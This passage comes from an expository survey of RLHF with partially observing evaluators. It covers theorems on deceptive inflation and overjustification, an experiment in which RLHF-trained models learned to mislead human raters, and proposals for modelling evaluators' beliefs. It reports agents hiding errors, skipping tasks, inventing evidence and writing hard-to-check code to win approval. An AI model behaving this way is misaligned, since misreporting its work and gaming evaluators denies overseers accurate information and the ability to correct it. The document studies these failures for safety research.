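The theorem classifies failures and doesn't predict how often they occur. Its second category is also wider than its name suggests. In another of the paper's examples, an agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work, while the log records only errors. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, either the installation succeeded or the agent never tried. Suppose Python is worth 1 point, a working NumPy adds 5, a failed attempt subtracts 1, and attempts succeed half the time. An evaluator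 who is 90% confident that a log without errors means NumPy was installed rates it at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5. An agent that skips NumPy always gets this rating, though its true return is 1. An agent that tries gets it half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 2.75, though its true return averages 3. RLHF therefore selects the agent that skips NumPy, because its average rating is higher.

This is deceptive inflation, but it also meets the definition of overjustification, even though an agent that quietly skips a job is not justifying anything. It meets the definition because the evaluator slightly underrates a real success (5.5 instead of 6), and an agent that never succeeds removes that error.

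Greater suspicion helps only sometimes. In the CUDA example, if the installation succeeds half the time, RLHF selects the right policy once the evaluator's suspicion exceeds 5/6. If it succeeds less than a third of the time, no level of suspicion is enough, because trying and hiding any failure always looks better than stopping. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping, and an occasional success looks excellent.

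Lang and colleagues also prove that the evaluator's ratings would be right on average if she knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly about it. She would then take silence as a sure sign of failure if the agent hides errors, but not if it stops. So her belief about what the AI did depends on what sort of agent she believes it is, and she would have to revise that second belief every time training changed the policy.

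### What a learner can recover if it knows the beliefs

If the learner has B, it can look for returns that would produce the evaluator's ratings given her beliefs, instead of treating the ratings as returns. In the NumPy example, this works completely. The unambiguous logs show that doing nothing is worth 0, a failed attempt at NumPy without Python is worth −1, and Python followed by a failed attempt is worth 0. A failed attempt therefore lowers the return by 1, so Python alone must be worth 1. The evaluator rated the log without NumPy at 5.5, having given a 10% probability to Python alone and 90% to a silent success. A silent success is therefore worth (5.5 − 0.1 × 1) / 0.9 = 6, which is correct, and the agent now tries to install NumPy.

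The calculation depends on returns being sums of rewards for single states, which lets the learner carry over the value of Python from one log to another. This is not enough in the CUDA example, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The learner can therefore infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the ratings. If the evaluator thinks each equally likely, her ratings fit a reward of 10 for both, but they fit equally well a reward of 30 for success with error messages suppressed and −10 for success with them shown. A learner that chose the second pair would train the agent to hide errors, even if it modelled her beliefs correctly.

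Lang and colleagues call what stays undetermined the ambiguity. It consists of every return function G′ that meets two conditions:

- B × G′ = 0, so adding G′ to the true return changes none of the evaluator's ratings;
- G′ is the sum of some reward function over the states of each trajectory.

With unlimited comparisons, the learner can find the true return up to a constant and an element of this set. If the set contains only zero, the learner can identify the best policy, because a constant doesn't change which policy is best. If the set contains more, the learner needs some other reason to prefer one candidate return to another, and a bad choice can be worse than ignoring the evaluator's beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, an evaluator cannot tell apart two equally poor options. Ordinary RLHF correctly prefers a third option that she can recognise. A learner that accounts for her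 beliefs could instead conclude that one of the poor options is very good and the other very bad, since the two values would cancel out in her ratings.

Lang and colleagues tested this in simulation with two settings of each example. They gave the learner an artificial evaluator's beliefs and exact choice probabilities. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of the four settings, while the learner given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. One of those three was the CUDA setting where success is unlikely. The theory leaves the answer open in that setting, and they attribute the learner's result there to luck.

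Nobody will know a real person's belief matrix exactly. A further theorem covers this case, provided that the ambiguity contains only zero and the error in B is small enough. If the learner's version of B is off by at most ρ, the error in the inferred return is at most

ρ × (size of G) × Q

where Q is a number that depends on B. The error therefore shrinks to nothing as the learner's model of the evaluator improves. But Q grows large when very different returns would lead to nearly the same ratings, and the NumPy example shows the effect. If the evaluator is 90% confident that silence means success and the learner assumes 85%, it values a silent success at about 6.3 instead of 6. If she is only 10% confident and the learner assumes 5%, it arrives at 11. In both cases the learner is wrong by five percentage points about what she believes, but in the second her rating contains so little information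 about silent successes that the mistake nearly doubles their value.

The learner must also know what the evaluator saw, or at least how likely each observation was. B soon becomes too large to write down, since it needs a column for every possible trajectory. Lang and colleagues concede that people in complex settings don't hold beliefs about whole trajectories, and suggest instead modelling people's expectations about a few features that matter for the reward. The next section discusses this idea.

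### Evaluators who had what they needed

The evaluator in these examples reasons well about an incomplete log. People also misjudge work that they can examine in full, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how much RLHF adds to this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two language models of about seven billion parameters, which are small and old by 2026 standards. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs for algorithmic problems.

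The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, hired through a freelancing site, and 10 students with experience in Python. The readers could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. Each task used 250 questions, and no evaluator knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

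Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other with general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with two or three simple tests.

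| Task and training signal | Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points in the three set-ups, while correctness hardly changed. In the worst case, the readers did worse than chance.

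Carelessness doesn't explain this, because the students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so the students relied more on their tests, which wrong programs now tended to pass. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The question-answering model had become better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer.

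Some of the effect comes from the set-up. The programming reward was designed to imitate the evaluators' blind spot, although the students' own tests were not used in training. The question-answering model received the question and the two answers but not the passage, so it could judge an argument by little except how it sounded. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead, correctness improved and people accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after ordinary RLHF. This suggests that the models learned to mislead because of the flawed reward rather than RLHF itself.

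They also tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. This kind of probe had been almost perfect at detecting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was little better than guessing on programs written after RLHF.

### Missing information and missing competence

Lang and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence for deceptive inflation, and the pattern fits, since approval rose while quality did not. But the cause is different. The log in the CUDA example omits the fact that the evaluator needs, so even an expert with a week to study it could do no better. The readers in the experiment had the whole passage, and the correct answers came from people who had read the same passage without a time limit. The readers therefore had the information they needed but lacked the time, and perhaps the skill, to use it.

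*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a small example of missing information. Each of twenty worked solutions has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. A judge who reads only the final answers can sort the solutions into ten groups, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. A longer or cleverer marking scheme can't separate the two, because the judge still sees only the answers.

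B can represent both causes, but they leave different marks on it. When two trajectories look the same, they share a row, so the learner gets one rating for both and can separate them only with help from elsewhere, as in the NumPy example. An evaluator who sees everything and judges it badly still has a row for each trajectory. Suppose a sound program is worth 2 and a flawed one −1, and she gives a probability of two thirds to the truth in either case. She rates the sound program at 1 and the flawed one at 0. A learner that knows how unreliable she is can solve two equations for the two values and recover 2 and −1, up to a constant. (The same matrix appears in one of the examples from Lang and colleagues, where it describes noisy observations.)

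An evaluator's known lack of competence can therefore be easier to correct for than a lack of information, as long as sound and flawed work still look somewhat different to her. RLHF tends to reduce that difference. If she becomes equally confident in flawed and sound programs, she will rate them the same, and the learner cannot use her ratings to tell them apart. A learner that measured her reliability on programs from before training would also be using an outdated figure, since the students accepted 30% of wrong programs before RLHF and 48% after it.

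In more recent work, human raters have also judged how a system did its work. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), a preprint from a small independent laboratory, ten volunteers read 29 matched pairs of AI sessions and judged whether the system had really complied with its instructions, complied in part or only appeared to comply. They worked from the text alone, and the main measure of their reliability excluded one rater who had been informed by a tool. Raters can err in such a task either because they miss a clue in the text or because the text doesn't contain one.

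The remedy depends on whether people missed errors they could have seen or were never shown them. More time, training or support with checking would have helped the readers who had three minutes, but it would not help someone whose log omits the errors. That person needs a fuller log, or a way to ask the system what it did and good reason to trust the answer. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining many cheap ratings of partly seen behaviour with a few expensive ones from evaluators who see everything.

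## Recovering values from feedback with a model of the evaluator's beliefs

Someone who reads a finished program comes away thinking that it probably works, that it is a little hard to follow and that it has no security holes. She doesn't assign a probability to every program it might have been. Lang and Forré model an evaluator's beliefs about features like these, replacing the belief matrix B from the previous section with a list of features and a number for how strongly the evaluator believes each one is present.

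Describing the evaluator's beliefs in terms of features makes the model much smaller. An agent that chooses among ten actions for twenty steps can produce 10²⁰ different sequences, and B would need a column for each. A list of fifty features needs only fifty numbers per trajectory. Features are also a more natural way to describe an evaluator who sees everything and misjudges it. If she reads a whole program and is wrong about whether it contains a security hole, B can represent her mistake only by treating her as unsure which program she is reading. With features, the mistake is represented as a wrong belief about the security hole.

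### The four parts of a belief model

A belief model has four parts:

- the features that the evaluator cares about;
- the ontology, which gives the true strength of every feature in every trajectory;
- the feature beliefs, which give the strength that she believes each feature has when she sees the trajectory;
- the permitted reward vectors, where a reward vector assigns a value to each feature.

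The features are her own concepts, so a story counts as cruel if she would call it cruel after reading it carefully. A strength can be a probability, a count or a degree. The true strengths form a matrix Λ, with a row for each trajectory and a column for each feature, and the believed strengths form a matrix E of the same shape. If r is her reward vector, then

true returns = Λ × r

ratings = E × r

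The same r appears in both lines because the evaluator applies her real values to what she thinks she saw. Her ratings therefore carry information about those values even when she is wrong about the trajectory.

The set of permitted reward vectors, V, encodes what the learner already knows about the form of her values. For example, it might require that a security hole carry the same penalty on every page of a website. V must be a linear space, meaning that adding two permitted vectors or multiplying one by a number gives another permitted vector. The matrix B is the special case in which each trajectory is its own feature.

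Lang and Forré work through an example about stories for children. In a version with simplified features, an evaluator skims four stories written by a language model, looking for cruelty, humour, a lesson and hard words. She misses a cruel prank on the last page of *The Goat*. In *The Kite*, she misses the lesson at the end and wrongly thinks the story is full of hard words.

| Story | What she believes it contains | Her rating | What it really contains |
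|---|---|---|---|
| *The Fox* | cruelty 1, hard words 1 | −3 | the same |
| *The Kite* | humour 1, hard words 1 | 1 | humour 1, lesson 1 |
| *The Owl* | lesson 1, hard words 1 | 0 | the same |
| *The Goat* | humour 2 | 4 | humour 2, cruelty 1 |

A learner that knows her beliefs can solve for her values one at a time. She thought *The Goat* contained two units of humour and nothing else, and she rated it 4, so a unit of humour is worth 2. For *The Kite*, 2 + hard words = 1, so hard words are worth −1. Cruelty is worth −3 + 1 = −2, from *The Fox*, and a lesson is worth 0 + 1 = 1, from *The Owl*. The reward vector is therefore −2 for cruelty, 2 for humour, 1 for a lesson and −1 for hard words.

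The learner can now apply these values to what the stories really contain. *The Kite* is worth 2 + 1 = 3 and *The Goat* is worth 4 − 2 = 2, so *The Kite* is the better story, although she rated it three points lower.

Ordinary RLHF would score *The Goat* at 4 and train the language model to write more stories like it. The learner can also misjudge how much the evaluator values features that she saw correctly. Suppose it is given the true contents of each story and assumes that she knew them too. Solving the same four equations with the true contents gives −8 for cruelty, 6 for humour, −5 for a lesson and 5 for hard words. These values wrongly imply that she likes hard words and dislikes lessons, but they reproduce all four ratings exactly, so the learner can't detect the error from the ratings. It would value a funny story with hard words at 11, when the story is worth 1 to her.

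### What the ratings leave open

The learner could solve the story example because four ratings were enough to determine four values. In general, several reward vectors may fit the same ratings, and it matters whether they also give the same returns.

Suppose r is the evaluator's real reward vector and r′ is another permitted one that fits her ratings equally well. Then E × r′ = E × r, so their difference d = r′ − r satisfies E × d = 0. This means d is in the kernel of E, written ker E. Since V is a linear space, d is also in V, and therefore in ker E ∩ V. Adding any vector in ker E ∩ V to r leaves every rating unchanged, so the learner can determine r only up to the addition of such a vector.

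The return functions that the learner might infer are therefore

Λ × r′ = Λ × r + Λ × d

where the first term on the right is the true return and the second is the possible error. Collecting the second term for every d in the overlap gives what Lang and Forré call the ambiguity:

Λ(ker E ∩ V)

A gap in the learner's knowledge of r does no harm if Λ also sends d to zero. For example, if every readable program has both good comments and good variable names, and the evaluator always sees both, the learner can't tell how much she values each. The learner doesn't need to know, because no program has one without the other.

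Their example about code shows a harmful gap. In a version of it, an evaluator reviews pages of a website. A working page is worth 3 points to her, readable code adds 1, and a security hole subtracts 5. The upload page works and its code is readable, but it has a security hole that she doesn't notice, so she rates it 4 although it is worth −1. The search page works and has no security hole, but its code is hard to read, so she rates it 3.

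The learner has an accurate model of what she believed about both pages, including that she missed the hole in the upload page. From the search page it infers that working is worth 3, and from the upload page that readability is worth 1. But she never believed that a page had a hole, so her ratings give no evidence of how much she would mind one. The learner can assign a hole any value t and still fit all her ratings. The upload page's return is then 4 + t, and t could be −5, 0 or 20. Many standard methods choose small numbers when several answers fit, so a learner using one of them would set t to 0 and continue to treat the upload page as the better one.

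One more page is enough to fix this. Suppose the login page works but has an obvious hole, and the evaluator notices it and rates the page −2. Since working is worth 3, a hole must be worth −5. The learner can then correct the upload page's score to −1, even though the evaluator never returns to that page or learns that she overlooked anything.

A belief model is complete when its ambiguity contains only zero, so that the ratings determine every return. If V permits every reward vector, Lang and Forré's condition for this is that the evaluator's feature beliefs span the combinations of features that can really occur. This means that the true contents of any trajectory can be written as a weighted sum of things she believed about the trajectories she rated. The three pages show why it works. With the strengths in the order working, readable, hole, the true contents of the upload page are

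(1, 1, 1) = (1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 1) − (1, 0, 0)

The three terms on the right are what she believed about the upload page, the login page and the search page. Ratings and returns both add up the same feature values, so the return of the upload page is the same combination of her ratings, 4 + (−2) − 3 = −1. If a real combination of features cannot be written in terms of her beliefs in this way, some change to the reward vector alters its return without altering any of her ratings.

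Completeness is different from accuracy. An evaluator who mistakes all humour for cruelty and all cruelty for humour is wrong about most stories, but a learner that knows this can correct the ratings by swapping the two. If an evaluator judges almost everything correctly but never notices one kind of flaw in any program, she can still leave a harmful gap. More ratings of the same kind of work won't close it. Somebody has to find or construct a case in which she does notice the flaw, or explain one to her.

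The repair also depends on the flaws in the login page and the upload page being the same feature. If she regards an exposed password as serious and a hole that lets strangers upload large files as a nuisance, the learner can infer little about the second from her reaction to the first. People tend to overlook subtle flaws and notice crude ones, so this problem is likely to be common. The learner can assume through V that both kinds are equally bad, but it can't check that assumption against the data.

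### A richer model in place of the true one

So far we have assumed that the learner knows the evaluator's features and her beliefs about them, but nobody has this information for a real person. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different belief model would give the right answer, and they require it to cover the true model.

Write the substitute's matrices as Λ̂ and Ê and its permitted reward vectors as V̂. The substitute covers the true model if, for every reward vector r that the evaluator might have, it contains some permitted vector r̂ with

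Λ̂ × r̂ = Λ × r and Ê × r̂ = E × r

So a single vector in the substitute has to reproduce both the evaluator's true returns and her ratings. The substitute does not need to use her features or otherwise resemble her thinking.

If the substitute covers the true model and is itself complete, the learner can use it to recover the true returns. Covering guarantees that at least one vector fits the ratings and gives the true returns. In a complete model, all vectors that fit the ratings give the same returns, so the learner can use any of them.

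The argument needs both conditions, but meeting one can make the other harder to meet. Suppose the learner divides humour into puns and slapstick, in case the evaluator values them differently. The new model covers the old one, since it can give both the same value. But if the humour in *The Goat* is puns and the humour in *The Kite* is slapstick, the learner now has to infer five values from four ratings. The ratings still fit a value of 2 for slapstick and −1 for hard words, but they also fit 0 for slapstick, 1 for hard words, −4 for cruelty and −1 for a lesson. With the second set of values, *The Kite* is worth −1 and *The Goat* is worth 0, so the learner can no longer tell which story is better. It could find out from the evaluator's rating of a fifth story that contains only slapstick.

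At the extreme, a model could give each trajectory two private features, one that counts only towards its return and one that counts only towards its rating. This model would be useless despite covering every conceivable evaluator, because the ratings would contain no information about returns. A useful model has to be rich enough to include the evaluator's concepts and restricted enough for the available ratings to determine the returns. Lang and Forré discuss this trade-off in an appendix.

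One way to establish covering is with a linear map (a table of weights) between the two sets of features. The same map must turn the substitute's true strengths into the evaluator's true strengths, and the substitute's believed strengths into the evaluator's believed strengths. If V̂ also permits the resulting reward vectors, the substitute covers the true model. In the humour example, the map adds puns and slapstick together and leaves the other features unchanged. The map has to exist, but the learner doesn't need to know it, because the learner fits the ratings in the substitute's own features.

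### Building the substitute from a foundation model

Lang and Forré suggest looking for such a substitute inside a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers adapt to many tasks. When a foundation model reads a program, it computes internal numbers called activations. Researchers can often predict whether a text has some property using a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of these numbers. If linear probes can detect the concepts that people care about, the activations could serve as the features of a belief model. Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary.

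It has four steps:

1. Adapt a copy of the foundation model to simulate the evaluator, and record its activations for each program that she rated. These stand in for her beliefs.
2. Train a linear probe to predict her ratings from these activations.
3. Run the capable model on the same or new programs without simulating her, and record its activations. These stand in for the true contents.
4. Apply the probe to the second set of activations, and use the result as the reward for training.

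In the ideal case, the simulated evaluator's activations represent the website's upload page as working and readable, with no hole. Fitting the probe to the three ratings gives the three features weights of 3, 1 and −5. The capable model's activations also represent the hole, so the probe scores the page at −1 when applied to them.

Developers could build the simulated evaluator in at least three ways. They could give a model only what the human evaluator saw, such as a log instead of the full run. They could give it everything, describe her expertise and the time she had, and instruct it to judge as she would. Or they could train it further on similar people's judgments of earlier work, including mistaken ones, until it reproduces them.

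The proposal relies on internal activations because feedback on behaviour has a basic limitation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves this limitation for the related problem of training an AI system to report honestly on things its developers can't observe. In the paper's running example, a system reads weather reports and answers questions. The developers can grade its answers about temperature and rainfall, which the reports contain, but not its answers about sunshine, which nobody measured.

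An honest system might answer with its own best estimate, while another answers with whatever the evaluators would judge to be true. As long as the evaluators are right about everything they grade, the two systems give the same answers and earn the same reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. If the evaluators make predictable mistakes in training, the system that imitates those mistakes earns more reward than the honest one.

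The result doesn't rule out the proposal from Lang and Forré, which uses activations as well as behaviour. It also concerns certainty, so a strategy that usually works would be consistent with it. But it shows how much depends on the third step. Two probes can predict the ratings equally well but give different scores when applied to the capable model, and we can't tell from the ratings which is right. Choosing between them requires assuming that the simulated and real contents use the same internal features.

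### Values that add up, and ratings that are exact

In the belief model, a rating is the sum of each feature's strength multiplied by its value. But people's values often interact. For example, a security hole matters a great deal in a page that works but hardly at all in one that doesn't run. The usual remedy is to add a feature for the combination, "a working page with a security hole", and give it its own value.

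But an evaluator who is unsure also needs a belief about how likely the two features are to occur together. Suppose she thinks a page has a 50% chance of working and a 50% chance of having a hole. A working page is worth 3, and a hole subtracts 5 only if the page works. The page's value to her then depends on how she thinks the features are related, even though her belief about each one stays the same. If she thinks every working page has a hole, the page is worth 0.5 × (3 − 5) = −1. If she thinks the features are independent, it is worth 1.5 − 0.25 × 5 = 0.25. If she thinks only broken pages have holes, it is worth 1.5.

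A distribution over trajectories would have included this information, which is part of what the model omits to stay smaller. Ten features form 45 pairs, and it is rarely clear in advance which pairs matter. Foundation models may help because their activations could already contain many such combinations, but each addition to the list also allows more ambiguity.

The calculations above also took the ratings as exact. Small rating errors can matter much more when the evaluator only faintly suspects a flaw. Suppose that instead of noticing the hole in the login page, she thinks there is a 10% chance of one. Her exact rating would be 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.5, and the learner could still work out that a hole lowers the page's value by 5. But if the rating form accepts only whole numbers, the learner concludes that a hole makes no difference if she rounds up to 3, and that it lowers the value by 10 if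 she rounds down to 2. The belief model can therefore be complete and the answer still unreliable, because completeness requires only that the feature appear somewhere in her beliefs, however faintly.

Most RLHF uses comparisons rather than ratings, and comparisons determine the ratings only up to a constant. The constant didn't matter in the model with B, but with features it can change which trajectory is best. In the evaluator's beliefs about the four stories, the feature strengths always add up to 2, so adding 2 points to the value of each feature raises every rating by 4 and leaves every comparison unchanged. But the real feature strengths add up to 3 in *The Goat* and 2 in *The Kite*. *The Goat* therefore gains 6 points and *The Kite* only 4, which makes *The Goat* the better story by 8 to 7.

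Comparisons among these four stories thus can't show which story is better, although exact ratings could. Adding a blank page to the comparisons would fix this. The blank page has none of the features, so its value is 0 no matter which features she likes, and the learner can measure the stories against it.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people's preferences also depend on what they think the agent in training is capable of. Someone comparing two short clips of a robot near a ball might prefer the one in which it looks about to succeed, and what she expects to happen next depends on how skilful she thinks the robot is. Their preference model includes such beliefs, and their theory bounds the error these beliefs can cause in the learned policy. Lang and Forré's framework could include "likely to succeed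 from here" as a feature, but the learner would then need to know how she estimates this as well as what she saw in the clip.

### Whether one probe can serve two models

The other assumptions are that a linear map can extract the evaluator's concepts from the foundation model's activations, and that the same map works for both the simulated evaluator and the capable model.

A more capable model may have learned finer concepts than people have, which is acceptable if people's concepts are sums of the finer ones. The problem is harder if the evaluator knows something that the model doesn't. A teacher may dislike a story because it resembles something that recently happened to a child in her class. No feature of the model corresponds to this, so the probe will attribute her rating to whatever else the story contains. *Confirmation bias a challenge for scalable oversight* (2026) reanalysed earlier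 oversight experiments and found that human evaluators had knowledge that the models lacked, which probably contributed to the good results. The paper predicts that this advantage will diminish as models improve, which would make it easier for a model's concepts to cover the evaluator's in the most capable systems, where covering is most needed.

The three ways of building the simulated evaluator create different problems for the shared map. Restricting the model's input leaves its weights unchanged, so a feature that means "this page has a hole" should mean the same in both sets of activations. Further training changes the weights and may change what the activations mean. The probe could then fit the simulated evaluator well but produce nonsense on the capable model.

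Instructing a model to simulate the evaluator can fail in a subtler way, because the model may represent her beliefs separately from its own, and the transfer requires both to use the same feature. A model that reads the whole upload page and then predicts her rating may represent both that the page has a hole and that she thinks it has none. The probe is fitted to predict her ratings, so it attaches the 5-point penalty to "she thinks there is a hole". When the capable model reads the page without simulating anyone, it doesn't need to represent what she thinks, so that feature stays at zero. The probe then scores the page at 4, as she did, even if the simulation predicted her ratings perfectly.

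Even if the map exists for ordinary programs, it may fail when a policy is trained on the probe's output. Training will favor programs that score well, including strange ones for which the activations no longer track the evaluator's concepts. The probe for flawed code that Wen and colleagues tested barely beat guessing after RLHF, which suggests a similar risk here, although that probe had a different purpose.

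### Simulating what someone fails to see

The simulated evaluator also has to make the same mistakes as the real one. Restricting the model's input reproduces mistakes that come from missing information. If the real evaluator saw only a log, a model that reads only the log lacks the same facts, although it may draw better conclusions from the log than she did.

Giving a model the same input as the evaluator doesn't work when she had the information but couldn't use it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends camera pictures and lidar data (laser distance measurements) to a human operator. The operator can't interpret the lidar data, but the AI system can use it to estimate the size and distance of objects. A model given the same input as the operator would therefore simulate an evaluator who understands lidar. For the same reason, a capable coding model that reads the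 whole upload page is likely to find the hole that the reviewer missed.

An overly competent simulation makes people seem indifferent to the flaws they are worst at noticing. The reviewer rated the upload page 4. If the simulation detects the hole in that page, the learner will infer that she noticed it too and didn't mind, and will lower its estimate of how much holes matter to her. The simulation can also be less competent than the reviewer. If she noticed the hole in the login page and the simulation didn't detect it, the learner has to attribute her low rating to some other feature of the page, and may infer that she dislikes that feature.

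Predicting her ratings well is only weak evidence that the simulation has her beliefs right, because wrong beliefs combined with wrong values can produce the same ratings. Developers would have to check the beliefs separately, for instance by asking her which flaws she noticed. A simulation can also predict when a person will object but get the reason wrong. The simulated users in *TellOnce* (2026) were good at predicting when AI researchers would correct a coding agent, but recovered the exact preference behind the correction in only 67% of cases.

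### The nearest experiments

Lang and Forré report no experiments, and no one appears to have tested their proposal directly yet. Several projects have worked on parts of it or on related ideas.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 forerunner, models annotators' knowledge and judgement by adjusting the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers can easily add this adjustment to existing training methods. But a belief model has to do more than give uncertain annotators less weight. With less weight, the learner would rely less on the rating of the upload page, but it still wouldn't treat that rating as evidence that the reviewer likes readable, working pages without holes.

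*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a model with a similar structure. The learner can't see the true state of the environment, so it forms beliefs by estimating a probability for each state from the history so far, and averages the reward over these probabilities. A reward model that uses only the latest observation can't distinguish two histories that end in the same observation, even if they justify different beliefs. The paper derives bounds on the error in the learned reward and shows that the benefit of using beliefs depends on how accurate they are and how many preferences are available. However, these beliefs come from a learned model of the environment and are meant to be accurate, whereas in Lang and Forré's setting the learner has to reproduce an evaluator's beliefs, including their errors.

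The closest experiment is *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026). They added to each training example a plain-language description of how faithful its feedback was. After training, they told the model that a highly faithful monitor was evaluating it, hoping it would behave as if it had been trained on good feedback. They tested this with deliberately wrong feedback, which rewarded bias in one setting and agreement with the user in the other.

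The method also relies on the idea that a learner should interpret feedback in light of how the evaluator goes wrong, but it leaves the interpretation to the model and doesn't separate the evaluator's beliefs from her values. Success would show that a model can behave better than its feedback if it has information that the feedback is poor, but not that anyone can recover what a mistaken evaluator wanted, or that a probe still measures the same thing when applied to a different set of activations.

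A small version of the missing experiment seems feasible with current tools. Researchers could plant known flaws in programs and ask reviewers to rate the programs and list the flaws they noticed. They could then fit one probe to the activations of a simulated reviewer and transfer it to the capable model, and fit a second probe directly to the capable model's activations. Finally, the reviewers could rate more programs after being told about every flaw. If the transferred probe predicted these informed ratings better than the directly fitted one, especially for flaws that reviewers usually miss, that would be the first real evidence for the proposal.

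## Beliefs about what the AI has learned from its teacher

The owner who stopped correcting her robot too early was wrong about what it had learned. Teachers choose examples based on what they think the learner already knows. When they are wrong, they repeat old lessons or leave out necessary ones.

The evaluators in the last two sections rated what they thought they saw. A teacher also considers how her example will affect the learner, so interpreting the example correctly requires modelling what she thinks the learner knows.

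### Teaching as a cooperative game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the original version of the assistance game. A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game is a Markov decision process with two players, a human and a robot. At each step, both see the state, choose an action and see what the other did. Their shared reward depends on a parameter θ. The robot doesn't know θ, so it starts with a probability distribution over the possible values and updates it by watching the human.

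Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human does the task as well as she can, as if the robot weren't there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove with an example that this can be a poor way to teach. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ points and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

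Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. If the human thinks only of her own output, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 points. A robot that expects this behaviour infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own output is worth only 1 point, but the robot infers that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her output falls by 0.02 points and the robot's rises by 4.1. Making one of each gives a higher combined total whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55).

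A robot that expects people simply to do the task well gives them a reason to teach it instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this in simulated grid navigation with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. A demonstrator who only collected reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A demonstrator who chose her path to teach the robot also visited other good spots, and the robot did better afterwards.

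They also prove that the players can play optimally using only the current state and the robot's current belief about θ. The human's best action therefore depends on the robot's belief, which she can't see.

### Actions that the robot reads as lessons

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, solve the game for a human who teaches imperfectly. Their human is pedagogic, meaning that she takes into account what the robot will learn from her actions. Their robot is pragmatic, meaning that it expects this and interprets her actions accordingly. Two formulas connect them:

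P(human's action | θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(state, robot's belief, both actions; θ))

robot's new belief in θ ∝ P(human's action | θ) × robot's old belief in θ

Q is the team's expected total reward after these actions. The first formula is Boltzmann rationality again, but the value of an action now includes its effect on the robot's belief. The robot chooses the action with the highest average Q, given its belief about θ and her likely responses.

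The teacher's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how she chooses her actions. Fisac and colleagues therefore look for a fixed point, a way of acting and a way of interpreting that are consistent with each other. They calculate it backwards from the last step of the task.

In one cooking example, a human wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. Both recipes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. The human waits instead of adding spinach. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't infer from this that she wants soup. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup.

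With four possible recipes, the chance of cooking the right one was as follows.

| How reliably the human chooses | Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| always the best action | 71% | 100% |

These calculations use a simulated human who behaves exactly as the robot assumes. Both the robot and the human change between the two columns, and the human teaches only in the second, so the table doesn't show how a pragmatic robot would do with a person who isn't teaching.

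The first formula also contains the robot's real belief. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that a human can't observe this belief, but they assume she can compute it or infer it from the robot's behaviour, and they treat her errors as random noise. But an owner who wrongly thinks her robot has learned about the rug will stay silent every time the subject comes up, so her errors aren't random.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether she minds the rug. If an owner minds and knows the robot is unsure, the robot expects her to correct it 90% of the time. It expects no correction from an owner who doesn't mind. If she stays silent, the robot's probability that she minds falls to 0.1 / 1.1, or 9%. But if there is a 50% chance that an owner who minds thinks the robot already knows, and therefore says nothing, silence lowers the probability only to 0.55 / 1.55, or 35%.

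There can also be more than one fixed point. If a human presses a red or a blue button, the robot could fetch the object of the same colour or the object of the other colour. Either convention works if both players follow it. People would probably settle on matching colours, but that preference doesn't come from the equations.

### When the human is not teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the human is teaching. They build up the reasoning one level at a time:

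1. A literal human does the task noisily well: P₀(demonstration | reward) ∝ exp(value of the demonstration).
2. A literal robot assumes a literal human: P₀(reward | demonstration) ∝ P₀(demonstration | reward).
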